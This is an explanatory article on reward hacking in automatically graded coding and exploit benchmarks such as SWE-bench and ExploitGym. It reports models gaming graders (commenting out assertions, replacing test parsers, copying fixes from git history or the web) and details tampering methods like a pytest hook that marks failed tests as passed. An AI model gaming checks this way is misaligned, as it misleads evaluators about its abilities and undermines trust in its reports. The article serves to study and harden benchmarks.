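# Reward hacking in automatically graded coding and exploit benchmarks

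## What an automated grader does and what counts as gaming it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. In many coding and security benchmarks, a program called the grader checks whether each attempt succeeded. It may run tests on the system's code, look for a crash in the target program, or require a secret string that only a successful attacker could have read. Developers and outside evaluators publish the share of successful attempts as a measure of ability. Reward hacking means getting that score by meeting the grader's condition without fulfilling the task's purpose.

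Most systems now being tested are agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command shell. An agent that can read files and run programs to fix a bug can also use those abilities to look for the answer or interfere with the check. NIST, the US standards institute, pointed out in a 2025 write-up on cheating in evaluations that the ability to run code gives agents many unintended ways to complete a task.

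### A bug-fixing task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a user's bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project's developers later resolved the issue with a change that also touched the tests. Their fix is the reference solution, or known correct answer. The benchmark's builders started with roughly 90,000 candidate changes and kept only those in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

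The prompt contains the text of the issue, and the task also includes the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, sets its limits and passes its work to the grader. In 2023 the harness did little more than pick some files and paste them into the prompt, whereas current agents usually search the codebase themselves. Either way, the model produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

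The grader restores the codebase to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the developers' tests (which the agent has not seen), applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. All of this happens in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. A parser then reads the printed log and marks each test as passed or failed, counting any test missing from the log as failed. The outcome depends on two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent's patch fixes the bug. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check whether the patch breaks something else.

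An oracle is the single check inside a grader that decides whether one condition holds. Here the condition is that every test on both lists passes. A task that meets it counts as resolved, and the reported score is the percentage of tasks resolved. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on an open-weight repair agent, still uses this rule. It reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clearer problem statements and sounder tests.

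### An exploit task

Security tasks follow the same pattern but produce a different kind of evidence. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a proof of concept, an input that shows that a vulnerability can be triggered, usually by causing a crash. The agent has to extend it into an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something for an attacker. In *ExploitGym*, the gain is running code with privileges that the attacker should not have.

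Suppose the vulnerable program is the video software FFmpeg, one of the projects in the set. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, the crashing input and a description of the flaw, but by default not the developers' patch. It works for up to two hours in a harness such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Its target is a separate copy of FFmpeg running in a container, which it can attack repeatedly and reset. The target holds a flag, a freshly generated secret string that no legitimate interface reveals. The agent submits a string, and the oracle compares it with the flag.

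A correct flag earns the point only if the agent used the intended vulnerability rather than an easier one. An LLM judge, a language model that reads a submission or transcript and gives a verdict, checks this in the record of the run. The reported score is the number of successful tasks for a model and its harness together, which was 157 of 898 for Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code and 120 for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI.

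In both benchmarks the oracle checks the result and does not directly assess the work behind it. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of the field, explains that most security benchmarks check outcomes because exploitation is open-ended and builders cannot list the acceptable methods in advance. Inferring ability from an outcome is valid only if the outcome is hard to reach without that ability.

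### Why builders prefer fixed code to a judge

A judge could in principle read the whole run and assess the work itself, but the time and computation this takes are reasons not to make it the main check. Claude Mythos Preview's successful ExploitGym runs took about 225 model calls on average, and the judge receives the full transcript. By contrast, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which scores how far an agent gets with a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine, reports that its fixed checks take tens of milliseconds on simple inputs and a few seconds on inputs that cause a crash.

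They put more weight on repeatability. Their grader always gives the same result for the same submission and random seed, which a language model cannot guarantee even at its least random setting. Verdicts may also change depending on which model is the judge. This matters beyond published rankings because the same graders often supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

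An agent can also game a judge that reads its output by persuading it, which wouldn't work on a test suite. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists judges without safeguards among the recurring flaws of benchmarks, because text in the output can trick them into giving a better score. It also cites several studies in which automated detectors of reward hacking were easily fooled.

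Lee and Brumley are defending their own design, and a repeatable check is not necessarily correct. A fixed check with a gap gives the wrong answer every time, and an agent that has found the gap can use it again on every task of the same form. Some questions are also hard to answer with fixed code, such as which of two bugs an exploit relied on, and ExploitGym uses a judge for that question.

### Reward hacking and what resembles it

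The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where developers have long had to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Recent definitions share a core idea, which *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) states perhaps most briefly: an agent takes shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its objective.

Papers differ on what counts as evidence of gaming. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands show its purpose, for example an edit to the program that collects the results. Attempts that the agent later undid, or that the environment blocked, still count. An admission in the model's reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, since the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based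 Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead uses an LLM judge to rate each response from 0 to 10. An answer that addresses the task but has touches apparently tailored to the evaluation gets a 3.

Hamin and Edelman wrote the 2025 guidance from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap "between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that undermines the validity of the measurement. The definition does not require that the model broke an explicit rule, or that it understood or should have understood what the evaluator wanted.

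One of CAISI's own cases shows the advantage of its rule. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, agents crashed the target server with a generic flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw that the task was about. The published CVE-Bench lists an unresponsive application among the goals it accepts, so an agent might reasonably believe it had done what the task asked. The score would still be no evidence that the agent can exploit the flaw. The *OWE-Bench* rule is better for judging a model's purposes, which matter when deciding whether to trust it, but readers of a results table need CAISI's rule.

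A false pass is credit for work that does not meet the intended requirement, and a false fail is refusal of credit for work that does. An honest false pass can be hard to distinguish from cheating. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented benchmark called BrokenBench. An agent writes a tool to find bugs in a target program, but the tool crashes because of its own memory error. The agent mistakes the crash for a bug in the target and reports it, and the grader awards the point because it checks only that something crashed. The agent was attempting the task and got it wrong. The same thing happens in bug fixing when a patch repairs half of the fault and no test covers the other half. This could also happen in SWE-bench, where only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests and the other 60% rely on a single one.

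CAISI's wording leaves such cases slightly unclear, because "exploits" suggests intent, which the rest of the guidance sets aside. Reward hacking and honest false passes inflate the score by the same amount, but they can be distinguished by how the agent earned the point. In reward hacking, the agent did something other than the task, while in an honest false pass it did the task badly and the oracle wrongly accepted the result.

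Training-data contamination happens before the run begins. If the fix or a write-up of the exploit was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce it from memory without running any suspicious commands. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect this to get worse as a benchmark ages and more write-ups of its vulnerabilities become public. CAISI instead uses "solution contamination" for cases where the agent finds the answer during the evaluation, say by searching the web for a walkthrough. Restricting access during the run prevents such searches but doesn't stop the model from recalling an answer it was trained on. The usual remedy for that is to use tasks newer than the model's training data, and Jimenez and colleagues built their collection process so that others could keep adding such tasks.

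A team that submits results could also cheat, for example by altering the benchmark's code before the run or building an agent around a trick. Wang, Li and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking in the rules for BenchJack, their tool for finding exploitable flaws in benchmarks. An attack counts only if it goes through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent and uses only what a model could see and do during an ordinary evaluation. These rules exclude tampering by the submitter, and the defences against it, such as independent reruns, have little to do with the design of the grader.

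### Sealing, and the three places where a grader can fail

A sealed grader has integrity and secrecy. Integrity means the agent cannot change the check, including the code that runs it and the files it compares against. Secrecy means the agent cannot learn the answer, such as the developers' fix or the flag for the current run. Builders can provide both without hiding how the grader works. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley give the agent documentation of the checks and let it rebuild its own copy of the target however it likes, but they grade on separate copies that the agent cannot alter, with secrets that change at every call.

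Usage of the word "sealed" varies. The code-editor company Cursor writes of having sealed the git history, the stored record of a project's versions, meaning only that it hid the history because an agent might find the finished fix there. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for workplace tasks, the word applies to the agent's process, which the developers seal before bringing in the grading files so that the agent and the files never share an environment.

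An agent can game a task by tampering with how the grader computes the score, reading the answer where the benchmark keeps it, or exploiting gaps in what the oracle accepts.

| Point of failure | SWE-bench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Where the grader computes the score | In a container that holds the agent's patch, from the log of a test run | In a comparison of the submitted string with the flag, then in a judge's reading of the transcript |
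| Where the benchmark keeps the answer | In the developers' fix, which is also public on GitHub | In a fresh flag outside the agent's permitted reach |
| What the oracle accepts | Any patch under which all the listed tests pass | Any string equal to the flag, however the agent obtained it |

Preventing agents from tampering with a grader or seeing its answers doesn't change which solutions the grader accepts. A test suite that no agent can modify or read will still pass a patch that fixes only the case the suite tests.

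CAISI's second category, "grader gaming", combines two of these points. It includes agents that passed unit tests by commenting out assertions, the lines that halt a program when something is wrong. It also includes the flooded servers, where the grader worked as written. Fixing the first problem means protecting the assertions, while fixing the second means writing a better success condition. Most of the eight flaw classes that Wang and colleagues drew up for BenchJack can be grouped by the same points. Three concern the computation: an environment shared by agent and grader, a grader that executes the agent's code, and trust in output that the agent can influence. Answers shipped with the test are a failure of secrecy. Weak string matching, gaps in the evaluation logic and judges that can be tricked concern what the check accepts. The eighth class, excessive permissions, doesn't fit under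 a single point because extra access can expose both the computation and the answer.

### How false passes change a ranking

The effect on a published score is simple arithmetic. Let p be the true solve rate, the share of tasks that the agent solves by the intended kind of work. Let s be the share of real solutions that the grader credits, and f the share of non-solutions that it credits. A fix that the agent copied counts as a non-solution here even if the code is correct. Then

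observed pass rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Take two models and a grader that credits 95% of real solutions.

| | p | s | f | Credit for real solutions | Credit for non-solutions | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 38% | 3% | 41% |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 33% | 13% | 46% |

Model B scores higher even though model A solves more tasks. B matches A's score once about 12% of its non-solutions pass the grader, so f does not have to be as high as 0.20.

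If s and f are the same for two models, the observed gap between them is (s − f) times the true gap, so a leaky grader moves their scores closer together but preserves their order as long as s exceeds f. It can reverse the order if f differs between the models, which is likely because f depends on what an agent tries as well as on what the grader lets through. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. NIST also notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that stick more closely to the intent of the instructions.

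False passes distort a benchmark's score most when true successes are rare. If 5% of attempts truly succeed (p = 0.05), and the grader passes 95% of those (s = 0.95) and 5% of the failures (f = 0.05), the observed pass rate is 9.5%, and half of those passes are false. Success rates on exploit benchmarks are also low (the best ExploitGym result above is about 17%), so these benchmarks can tolerate far fewer false passes than a coding benchmark on which most agents pass most tasks.

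It is hard to estimate how large the second term is in practice. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts and found success through cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on the internal CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they found looked-up solutions in at least 0.1% of logs and grader gaming in at least 0.2%. These figures cover only cheating, and the second term also includes honest false passes.

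## Tampering with the process that computes the score

Tampering with the computation can inflate a benchmark score more than reading the answer or exploiting a weak test. The tasks in a benchmark usually share their grading code, so an alteration that works on one task tends to work on all of them. In the formula above, s and f both rise to about 1, which brings the observed pass rate close to 100% however few tasks the agent can solve.

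An agent can tamper with its score when the grader runs in an environment the agent can change or relies on output the agent can write. Benchmark builders often end up with both faults because a test has to run the agent's program, and the easiest place to run it is the container that already holds the program and its dependencies.

### How one added file passes every task in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the container that holds the agent's patch. The grader restores the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so an agent gains nothing by weakening those tests. But the grader leaves in place any new files the patch creates. Most of the projects run their tests with pytest, a program that automatically loads any configuration file with a certain name. Developers normally use these files for jobs such as preparing test data, but the files can also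 register hooks, which are pieces of code that pytest calls at fixed points. One of these points comes just after a test finishes, when pytest is about to report the result.

Wang and colleagues submitted a patch that adds a nine-line configuration file and doesn't fix the bug. The developers' tests run against the faulty code, and the ones that check for the bug fail. A hook in the file then changes each result to "passed" before pytest reports it. The parser finds every required test marked as passed in the log, and the grader counts the task as resolved. The file contains nothing specific to any bug, and the same patch worked on all 500 tasks.

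The weak point in this example is the log, which the grader treats as a neutral record even though the agent's code was running in the process that produced it. This problem can occur even if the tests are good, and the agent never sees them. The agent also doesn't need access to the grading container, because the grader itself puts the patch there as a normal submission. Locking the container while the agent works would therefore not help.

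### The same fault in other benchmarks

SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind, with tasks in several programming languages. Its grading container holds both the parser and the agent's patch. In the demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the patch adds code that runs when the tests start and replaces the parser with one that lists every test it can find as passed. The scoring rule checks only that the required tests are among those listed as passed, so listing extra tests does not affect the score. The patch got its code running in different ways for Python and Go projects. For some JavaScript projects, the attack did not need to replace the parser, which already accepted results printed by the program under test. The approach worked on all 731 tasks.

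Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks to complete at a command line, copies its tests into the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot edit them. But the test script first downloads its test runner using the container's own download program, which an agent with administrator rights can replace during its session. When grading starts, the script then installs a fake test runner that reports success without running any tests. This worked on every task the auditors tried.

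In FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long programming tasks, the grader writes the score to a file, which the harness then reads. The agent can write to the same folder beforehand, so if an error stops the grader early, the harness reads whatever score the agent left there.

An agent can tamper with a grader even when the two do not share a container. AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, received the agent's final answer to a database question as text. If the text had a certain form, the grader executed it as Python code with the grader's own privileges. A single crafted answer could replace the function that compares answers, so that every later database question passed. Database questions made up 300 of the benchmark's 903 tasks.

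The problem is older than these recent demonstrations. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) listed test cases that could be modified among the flaws of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

### What models have done without being told to

An auditor who tries to break a grader shows how much a score could be inflated, but the actual inflation in published scores depends on whether models try such attacks during ordinary runs. Wang and colleagues say they did not show that models do this, and that some of their attacks might be hard for a model to devise.

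The best-known evidence on unprompted behaviour, now dated, comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. The post concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model of that time. On one task in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run. Wang and colleagues later cited METR's work as showing that o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. The techniques included inspecting the grader's running state and replacing its functions in memory, which is tampering in the strict sense.

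Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another of METR's task sets. METR suggested that this was because the agent could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. METR added that the difference could have other causes, since the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and the two sets used different harnesses. If seeing the scoring function does encourage attempts, benchmark builders have some reason to hide it. Hiding it would reduce attempts but would not make it harder to alter.

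A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot in December 2025 repeated part of this work on a RE-Bench task about speeding up model training. An LLM judge found reward hacking by o3 in all ten runs. Telling the agent explicitly that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference one made no difference. Adding a sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the count to three in ten. Ten runs of one task are too few to establish a general rule, and the participant called the effect brittle. Still, since the threat reduced reward hacking and the clearer instructions did not, the result suggests that o3's behaviour did not come from misunderstanding the task.

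More recently reported rates are lower. In SWE-Marathon, whose software tasks run for hours, agents bypassed the verifier (the grading program) in 10.2% of runs, as cited in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). The audit of *OWE-Bench*, published in November 2026, found an exploit attempt of any kind in 1.3% of trials. *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair broken production systems, reported attempts by every model in its own 3,000 trials, though the language models that judged the transcripts agreed poorly in some cases.

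The 30%, 10% and 1% figures do not show a falling trend, because they come from different models on different tasks and each team counted differently. *OWE-Bench* applies the strict rule described earlier, while the METR figure covers reward hacking in general on tasks with an exposed scoring function. The newer figures establish only that the behaviour has persisted into 2026 models and that its frequency varies greatly between benchmarks.

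### Remedies and what each one stops

Wang and colleagues repaired the benchmarks they had broken and then attacked them again. The best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the data the grader reads came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. The usual remedies mostly create this separation, and they protect against different attacks.

#### Grading in a separate environment

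The harness copies the finished work out of the agent's container and grades it in a fresh container or on a fresh machine with its own tools. A replaced download program, a score file written in advance or a process left running in the background stays in the agent's container. This blocks the methods that the attacks on Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE used.

Some tasks have to be graded in the same environment the agent worked in. In Incident-Arena, the agent repairs a live system that must keep running while it is graded. Fu and colleagues therefore end the agent's process first, then measure the system for three minutes under continuing traffic. They keep the checks and their secrets outside what the agent is permitted to access. Isolation can still fail. In an earlier version of one of their tasks, an agent reached the grader through a flaw in the environment.

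Running the tests in a new container would not by itself have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the patch containing the attack is applied wherever the tests run.

#### Pristine copies of the source and tests

A grader can take from the agent only the files that the task asks for and supply everything else, including the checking code, from an untouched copy. Commenting out an assertion in a test, as some agents did in CAISI's logs, then has no effect on the score, and neither does any other edit to the tests or to the scripts that collect or score the results.

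SWE-bench does this for a list of test files, but the attack used a file that was not on the list. Forbidding dangerous file names was not enough to prevent such attacks. When Wang and colleagues made the grader reject any patch that touched pytest's configuration files, their next attack put similar code in an ordinary source file that the program loads anyway, and it passed 400 of the 500 tasks. If designers list the permitted files instead of the forbidden ones, they do not have to anticipate every file an attack could use. In bug-fixing benchmarks, however, a genuine repair may need to change almost any source file, so the permitted list is long and every file on it can contain code that runs during the tests.

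#### A result channel that the agent cannot write to

The verdict should come from a process that the agent's code cannot reach and travel over a path that the code cannot write to. ExploitBench's per-call secrets serve the same purpose. Two of the repairs show how easy it is to protect only part of that path.

The repaired Terminal-Bench grader put a long random string before and after the test output and ignored everything outside them. An agent could not guess the strings, so it could not forge a complete message. But it could replace the command shell that ran the tests, so that false results appeared between the genuine strings. Wang and colleagues conclude that this method protects the results in transit but does not ensure that they are genuine.

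For SWE-bench Pro, the repair moved the parser out of the container, cut off the network and made the folder with the grading files read-only. This worked far better, but the next attack still succeeded on 171 tasks (23%), all in Python projects. The method did not work on the 465 tasks in other languages. The agent could no longer alter the parser, but its code could still change the reported results in the log that the parser read.

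Closing that gap requires separating the program under test from the grader. The grader sends the program an input and compares the output with an expected value that only the grader holds, so the program can return a wrong answer but cannot mark it correct. In SkillsBench, a benchmark of specialised computing tasks, one repaired task ran the agent's function in a separate process this way, and the second attack failed on it. SWE-bench cannot easily do the same because it uses the developers' own tests, which normally load the project's code into their own process and call it directly.

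#### Structured output

Several graders search printed text for a word such as "passed" next to the name of a test, but any program that can print can produce such a line. A structured result has fixed fields and permitted values, and the grader rejects anything that doesn't fit. The grader should also treat the agent's answer strictly as data. The repair to AgentBench made this change, so the grader now marks text that it previously ran as code as a wrong answer.

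Wang and colleagues expect structured output to fix the remaining vulnerability in SWE-bench Verified, but that seems optimistic unless the channel carrying the output is also secure. SWE-bench Pro already stored its results in a structured file, and the replacement parser wrote a well-formed one. A strict format stops accidents and crude forgeries, but it doesn't protect against an agent that controls the program writing the file.

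#### No credit when the grader crashes

A grader also needs a rule for runs in which it produces no result, and several benchmarks had the wrong one. Terminal-Bench checked whether all the test results were passes, and in Python that check returns true for an empty list, so a run in which no tests ran counted as a success. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, caught any error during scoring and returned an empty score, which later steps did not treat as a failure. An agent could trigger such an error on purpose by submitting impossible values in the right format.

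The remedy is to require positive evidence of success and treat everything else as failure. In Incident-Arena, a task fails if the evidence is missing or malformed. The repaired SWE-bench Pro grader is stricter. It requires every expected test to appear as passed, rejects the run if any of them also appears as failed, and checks that the test program ended normally. These checks catch a false "passed" line printed after a real failure.

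Scoring a run as a fail whenever grading breaks down produces more false fails, since a network fault or a full disk will now lose an agent a point it had earned. Fu and colleagues address this by repeating a run only when the benchmark's infrastructure or the harness caused the failure, under a policy they fixed before the evaluation began. Leaving failed runs out of the total would be a poor alternative, because an agent could then improve its average by crashing the grader on tasks it could not solve.

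Benchmark builders can find many of these errors with little effort by running an agent that does nothing. If it scores above zero on a task, the grader is giving credit by default. Fu and colleagues ran this check on every task and also required a known correct repair to pass.

### OWE-Bench as a test of the remedies

*OWE-Bench* combines most of these measures and reports what happened when agents encountered them. Its 26 engineering tasks give an agent 4 to 18 hours to produce, for example, a faster database engine or an aircraft design. When the agent submits, the harness freezes only the files the task names in advance. A separate verifier without a network connection then evaluates them, using its own copies of the source code and checking tools. Packages the agent installed do not carry over. A missing or invalid submission gets the lowest possible score. The builders confirmed for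 each task that the unchanged starting files earn exactly the baseline.

Before accepting a task, the builders also told agents to maximise the score without doing the engineering. In some of these trials, they gave the agents the verifier's source code.

Fourteen models then attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. Language models read every trial, and people checked each finding that counted. This review found exploit attempts in 38 trials, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. For instance, one model, Inkling, edited the program that collects its changes to hide edits outside the permitted folders, then later undid this. The edit could not have helped, because the verifier used its own source and checking code. Beam 1.0 renamed unchanged starter code in four trials to get it past a check on submissions, and all four scored zero.

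This is good evidence that the remedies work against what current models try on their own, but the number of real tests is small. Ten of the 38 trials reused worked examples in a design task, seven added shortcuts for particular functions in a programming task, and two stored notes outside the permitted workspace, so at most 19 can have involved tampering with the grader. If those attempts were independent, zero successes in 19 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 15%. The structural argument is stronger evidence than the count, because an edit to a tool that the verifier never loads cannot affect the result, however often an agent tries it. But that argument holds only while the verifier remains separate from the tools the agent can edit, and the benchmark's own builders carried out the audit.

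Eight attempts of other kinds did earn some reward. Six came from the design task, which asks for a program that converts unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. The agents' programs instead used the part's name to select stored public examples, or pieces cut from them, and returned those. The other two were the trials with notes outside the workspace, and the auditors could not tell how much the notes had contributed. The builders set all eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no rank. Isolation did not affect the six design programs, because the verifier ran them as intended, measured the shapes they returned and scored those shapes correctly under its rules.

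## Finding the answer instead of working it out

The design programs in OWE-Bench earned points by returning stored examples to a verifier that nobody had tampered with. A more common version of this problem occurs in bug-fixing benchmarks, where an agent finds the developers' own fix and submits it. Benchmark builders keep a task only if the developers' fix passes the tests, so a copy of that fix is the one submission certain to pass. Protecting the grading code doesn't prevent this, because the fix is somewhere the agent can look.

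### Why the answer already exists

Benchmark builders take tasks from past work because it comes with a way to check answers. OpenAI notes that SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks automatically from the change history of public and private projects. Each change supplies a problem, a solution and tests with little effort, but in a public project the solution is online before the benchmark exists. Security tasks have the same weakness. A known vulnerability usually has a public advisory and a patch that shows which lines were wrong, and sometimes a published exploit. For old hacking contests, competitors' write-ups explain how they solved each challenge and sometimes include the flag.

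In bug-fixing tasks, the answer may even be inside the task's container. Git stores each saved version of a project as a commit. Returning the files to the commit before the fix leaves later commits, including the fix, in storage unless someone deletes them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of leading coding models on 20 tasks from projects such as Linux and FFmpeg, points out that copying a project also copies its record of remote branches, which can include commits made after the task's starting point. The lookups it lists range from reading a branch's later history, which looks like ordinary work, to searching git's internal storage.

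### What evaluators found in their logs

CAISI searched its old transcripts with a language model and had people confirm each case. On the 40 Cybench challenges, which come from past contests, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. CAISI found no such success by the other nine models. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted the match, which worked because the benchmark had kept the contest's flag. A fresh flag for each run, as in ExploitGym, would have made the copied string useless, although the agent could still have followed the walkthrough's steps. CAISI had also left one solution string in a configuration file that agents could open, and some found it.

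CAISI found that o3 passed two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by reading a newer version of the code and using it. Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits in the git history, but none contained the fix for its own task. These results are for models from 2025, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

DebugML's *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* reports cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or about 3.4%. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, but that total includes failed runs. Because most agents fail most hard challenges, cheating can look negligible as a share of all logs yet be several times more common among successful runs, which determine the score.

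IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model released around the start of 2026, was a much more serious case. Its developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and published the runs. Readers found that the model had copied the answer from the commit history in about a quarter of them. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding unexpected behaviour in agent logs, attributes this to outdated container images that still held the later patches. The corrected score was 76.2%. Searches of the commit history made up only 2.0% of the actions the paper examined, so someone skimming a few runs could easily have missed them.

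Reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same leftover commits in the official SWE-bench images. The developers demonstrated the tendency by training another model, Qwen3-32B, on the uncleaned images and counting git-related keywords in its runs. This measure is crude because it also counts innocent searches.

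*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, in which its Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The score of about 64% would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found that the model had been reading the fixes in the repository history.

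### Cursor's comparison of open and sealed runs

The most informative measurement on newer models comes from Cursor. Cursor benefits commercially from a finding that public benchmarks leak, because it trains its own model, Composer, and promotes a private benchmark, CursorBench, as an alternative to tests built from public projects. But the study also found that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which Cursor had little reason to publicize.

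Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit in which a language model read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor saw the problem and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of runs, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

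Jain reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It removes the git history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to approved package registries, the sites from which programmers install software libraries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Jain's fuller results are for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

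| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The leak changed both the ranking and the apparent rate of progress. Composer 2.5 came ninth of the 18 configurations in the standard harness and last in the strict one. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points when the models could reach the answers and by 6 when they couldn't, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared.

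The drop also increases with effort. Opus 4.8 lost about 4 points at medium effort and 9 at maximum, and attempts to find the answer became more frequent when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping. An agent that works longer has more opportunities to search, and it may also notice that a bug is old. In one task based on a 2019 jq issue, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container. That copy already included the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent concluded that a solution must exist and searched for it.

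A separate experiment supports the git history part of this result. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tested four Qwen models on SWE-bench Pro with a prompt that required them to check a file's history before editing it. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained about 21% under this prompt, but its score dropped to 43.4% once the later history was removed. The other three models also scored lower without it. The prompt never told the models to look for the fix, but checking a file's history, which a careful engineer might do anyway, was enough to reveal the answer in a badly prepared container.

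### How much of the score the model could have earned anyway

Jain's audit suggests that Opus 4.8 could have solved about three quarters of the tasks for which it retrieved fixes without doing so. Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of its 87.1% score, or about 55 points. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself, its score under the strict harness would have fallen to about 32%. It fell to 73.0%, a loss of 14 points. On this estimate, the model could solve the tasks behind the other 41 points without retrieval.

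The IQuest case fits this pattern. The model copied the fix in about a quarter of its runs, but its corrected score was only about five points lower. An agent may look up a fix simply because that is quicker than writing one.

The estimate for Opus 4.8 rests on several assumptions:

- The audited runs have to be the ones behind the 87.1% score, or at least very similar, and random variation between runs has to be small.
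- The auditor has to recognise retrieval correctly. If only 40% of the successes had really used a retrieved fix, those fixes would account for 35 points, and the model could have earned about 60% of them unaided.
- The strict harness has to block retrieval completely. It probably doesn't, because package registries carry later releases of many projects, and those releases contain the fix. CAISI saw o3 install a newer version of a library and read its source. If Opus 4.8 did the same in the strict harness, 73.0% overstates what it can do alone.
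- Losing the web must not hurt honest work. If some of the 14 lost points came from missing documentation, the copied fixes mattered even less than the calculation suggests.

Some of the tests demand something the task never specified, such as exact wording or a particular order. A correct fix written independently can fail such a test, whereas a copy of the developers' fix passes it. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues, collected 119 tasks that people had reported as faulty in the same public set of 731 and revised 102 of them, according to Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). In 75 cases the problem was a test of this kind. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that 35% of the public tasks have such tests, based on the agreement of two LLM judges.

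Some of the 14 points may therefore come from tasks where the grader rejected a working fix from Opus 4.8. Blocking access to the answer lowers scores and loosening unfair tests raises them, so a benchmark that makes only one of these changes is still biased.

The calculation also shows that the p in the earlier formula depends on the conditions of the run. If copied fixes count as non-solutions, Opus 4.8 solved about 32% of the tasks in the open harness, but up to 73% when it had to work out the fixes itself. The rerun is therefore needed to measure the model's ability, which subtracting the copied fixes from the original score would badly underestimate.

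### Removing the history

The easiest remedy is to delete the commits that contain the answer. The research group Epoch AI removes all git history after the date of the original issue, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark. This leaves the older history, which an engineer might use to find out when a bug appeared. Jain's harness removes all history, which is simpler to get right but takes away a legitimate source of information.

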